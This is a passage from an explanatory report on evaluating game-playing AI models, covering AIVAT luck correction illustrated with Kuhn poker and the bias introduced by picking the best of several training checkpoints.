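Before the deal in Kuhn poker, the first player can expect to lose 0.06 chips under optimal play. After drawing the king, the player can expect to win 1.17, so the card was worth about 1.22 chips. If the player goes on to win 2 chips, subtracting the card's value leaves a corrected result of about 0.78, before a similar correction for the opponent's card. Good and bad luck cancel out on average, so the correction doesn't favour either player. AIVAT can also correct for the luck in a player's random choices when the researchers know that player's strategy.

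*AIVAT* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that it cuts the data needed by a factor of ten. *PokerSkill* (2026) claims a factor of 30, which would make its 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 ordinary ones. The method needs good estimates of what each situation is worth, which are available for poker but would be much harder to produce for a debate or a free conversation.

### Choosing which version to test

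Researchers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and must choose which one to test. Reporting the best of several, as He and colleagues did for their main run, partly selects for luck. If six equally good checkpoints each play 360 games, the best result will be about 3 points too high on average, more than half of the 5-point difference the test is supposed to detect.

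One solution is to fix the checkpoint in advance. Tabacof and Joglekar chose theirs by the number of training steps, even though one of their sellers did best in validation 24 steps earlier. Another is to choose each model's best checkpoint on a separate set of games, with starting positions and opponents that differ from those in the final test. These should be games of the kind the model trained on, because choosing the werewolf model's checkpoint by its results at poker or debate would select for the transfer the researchers want to measure.
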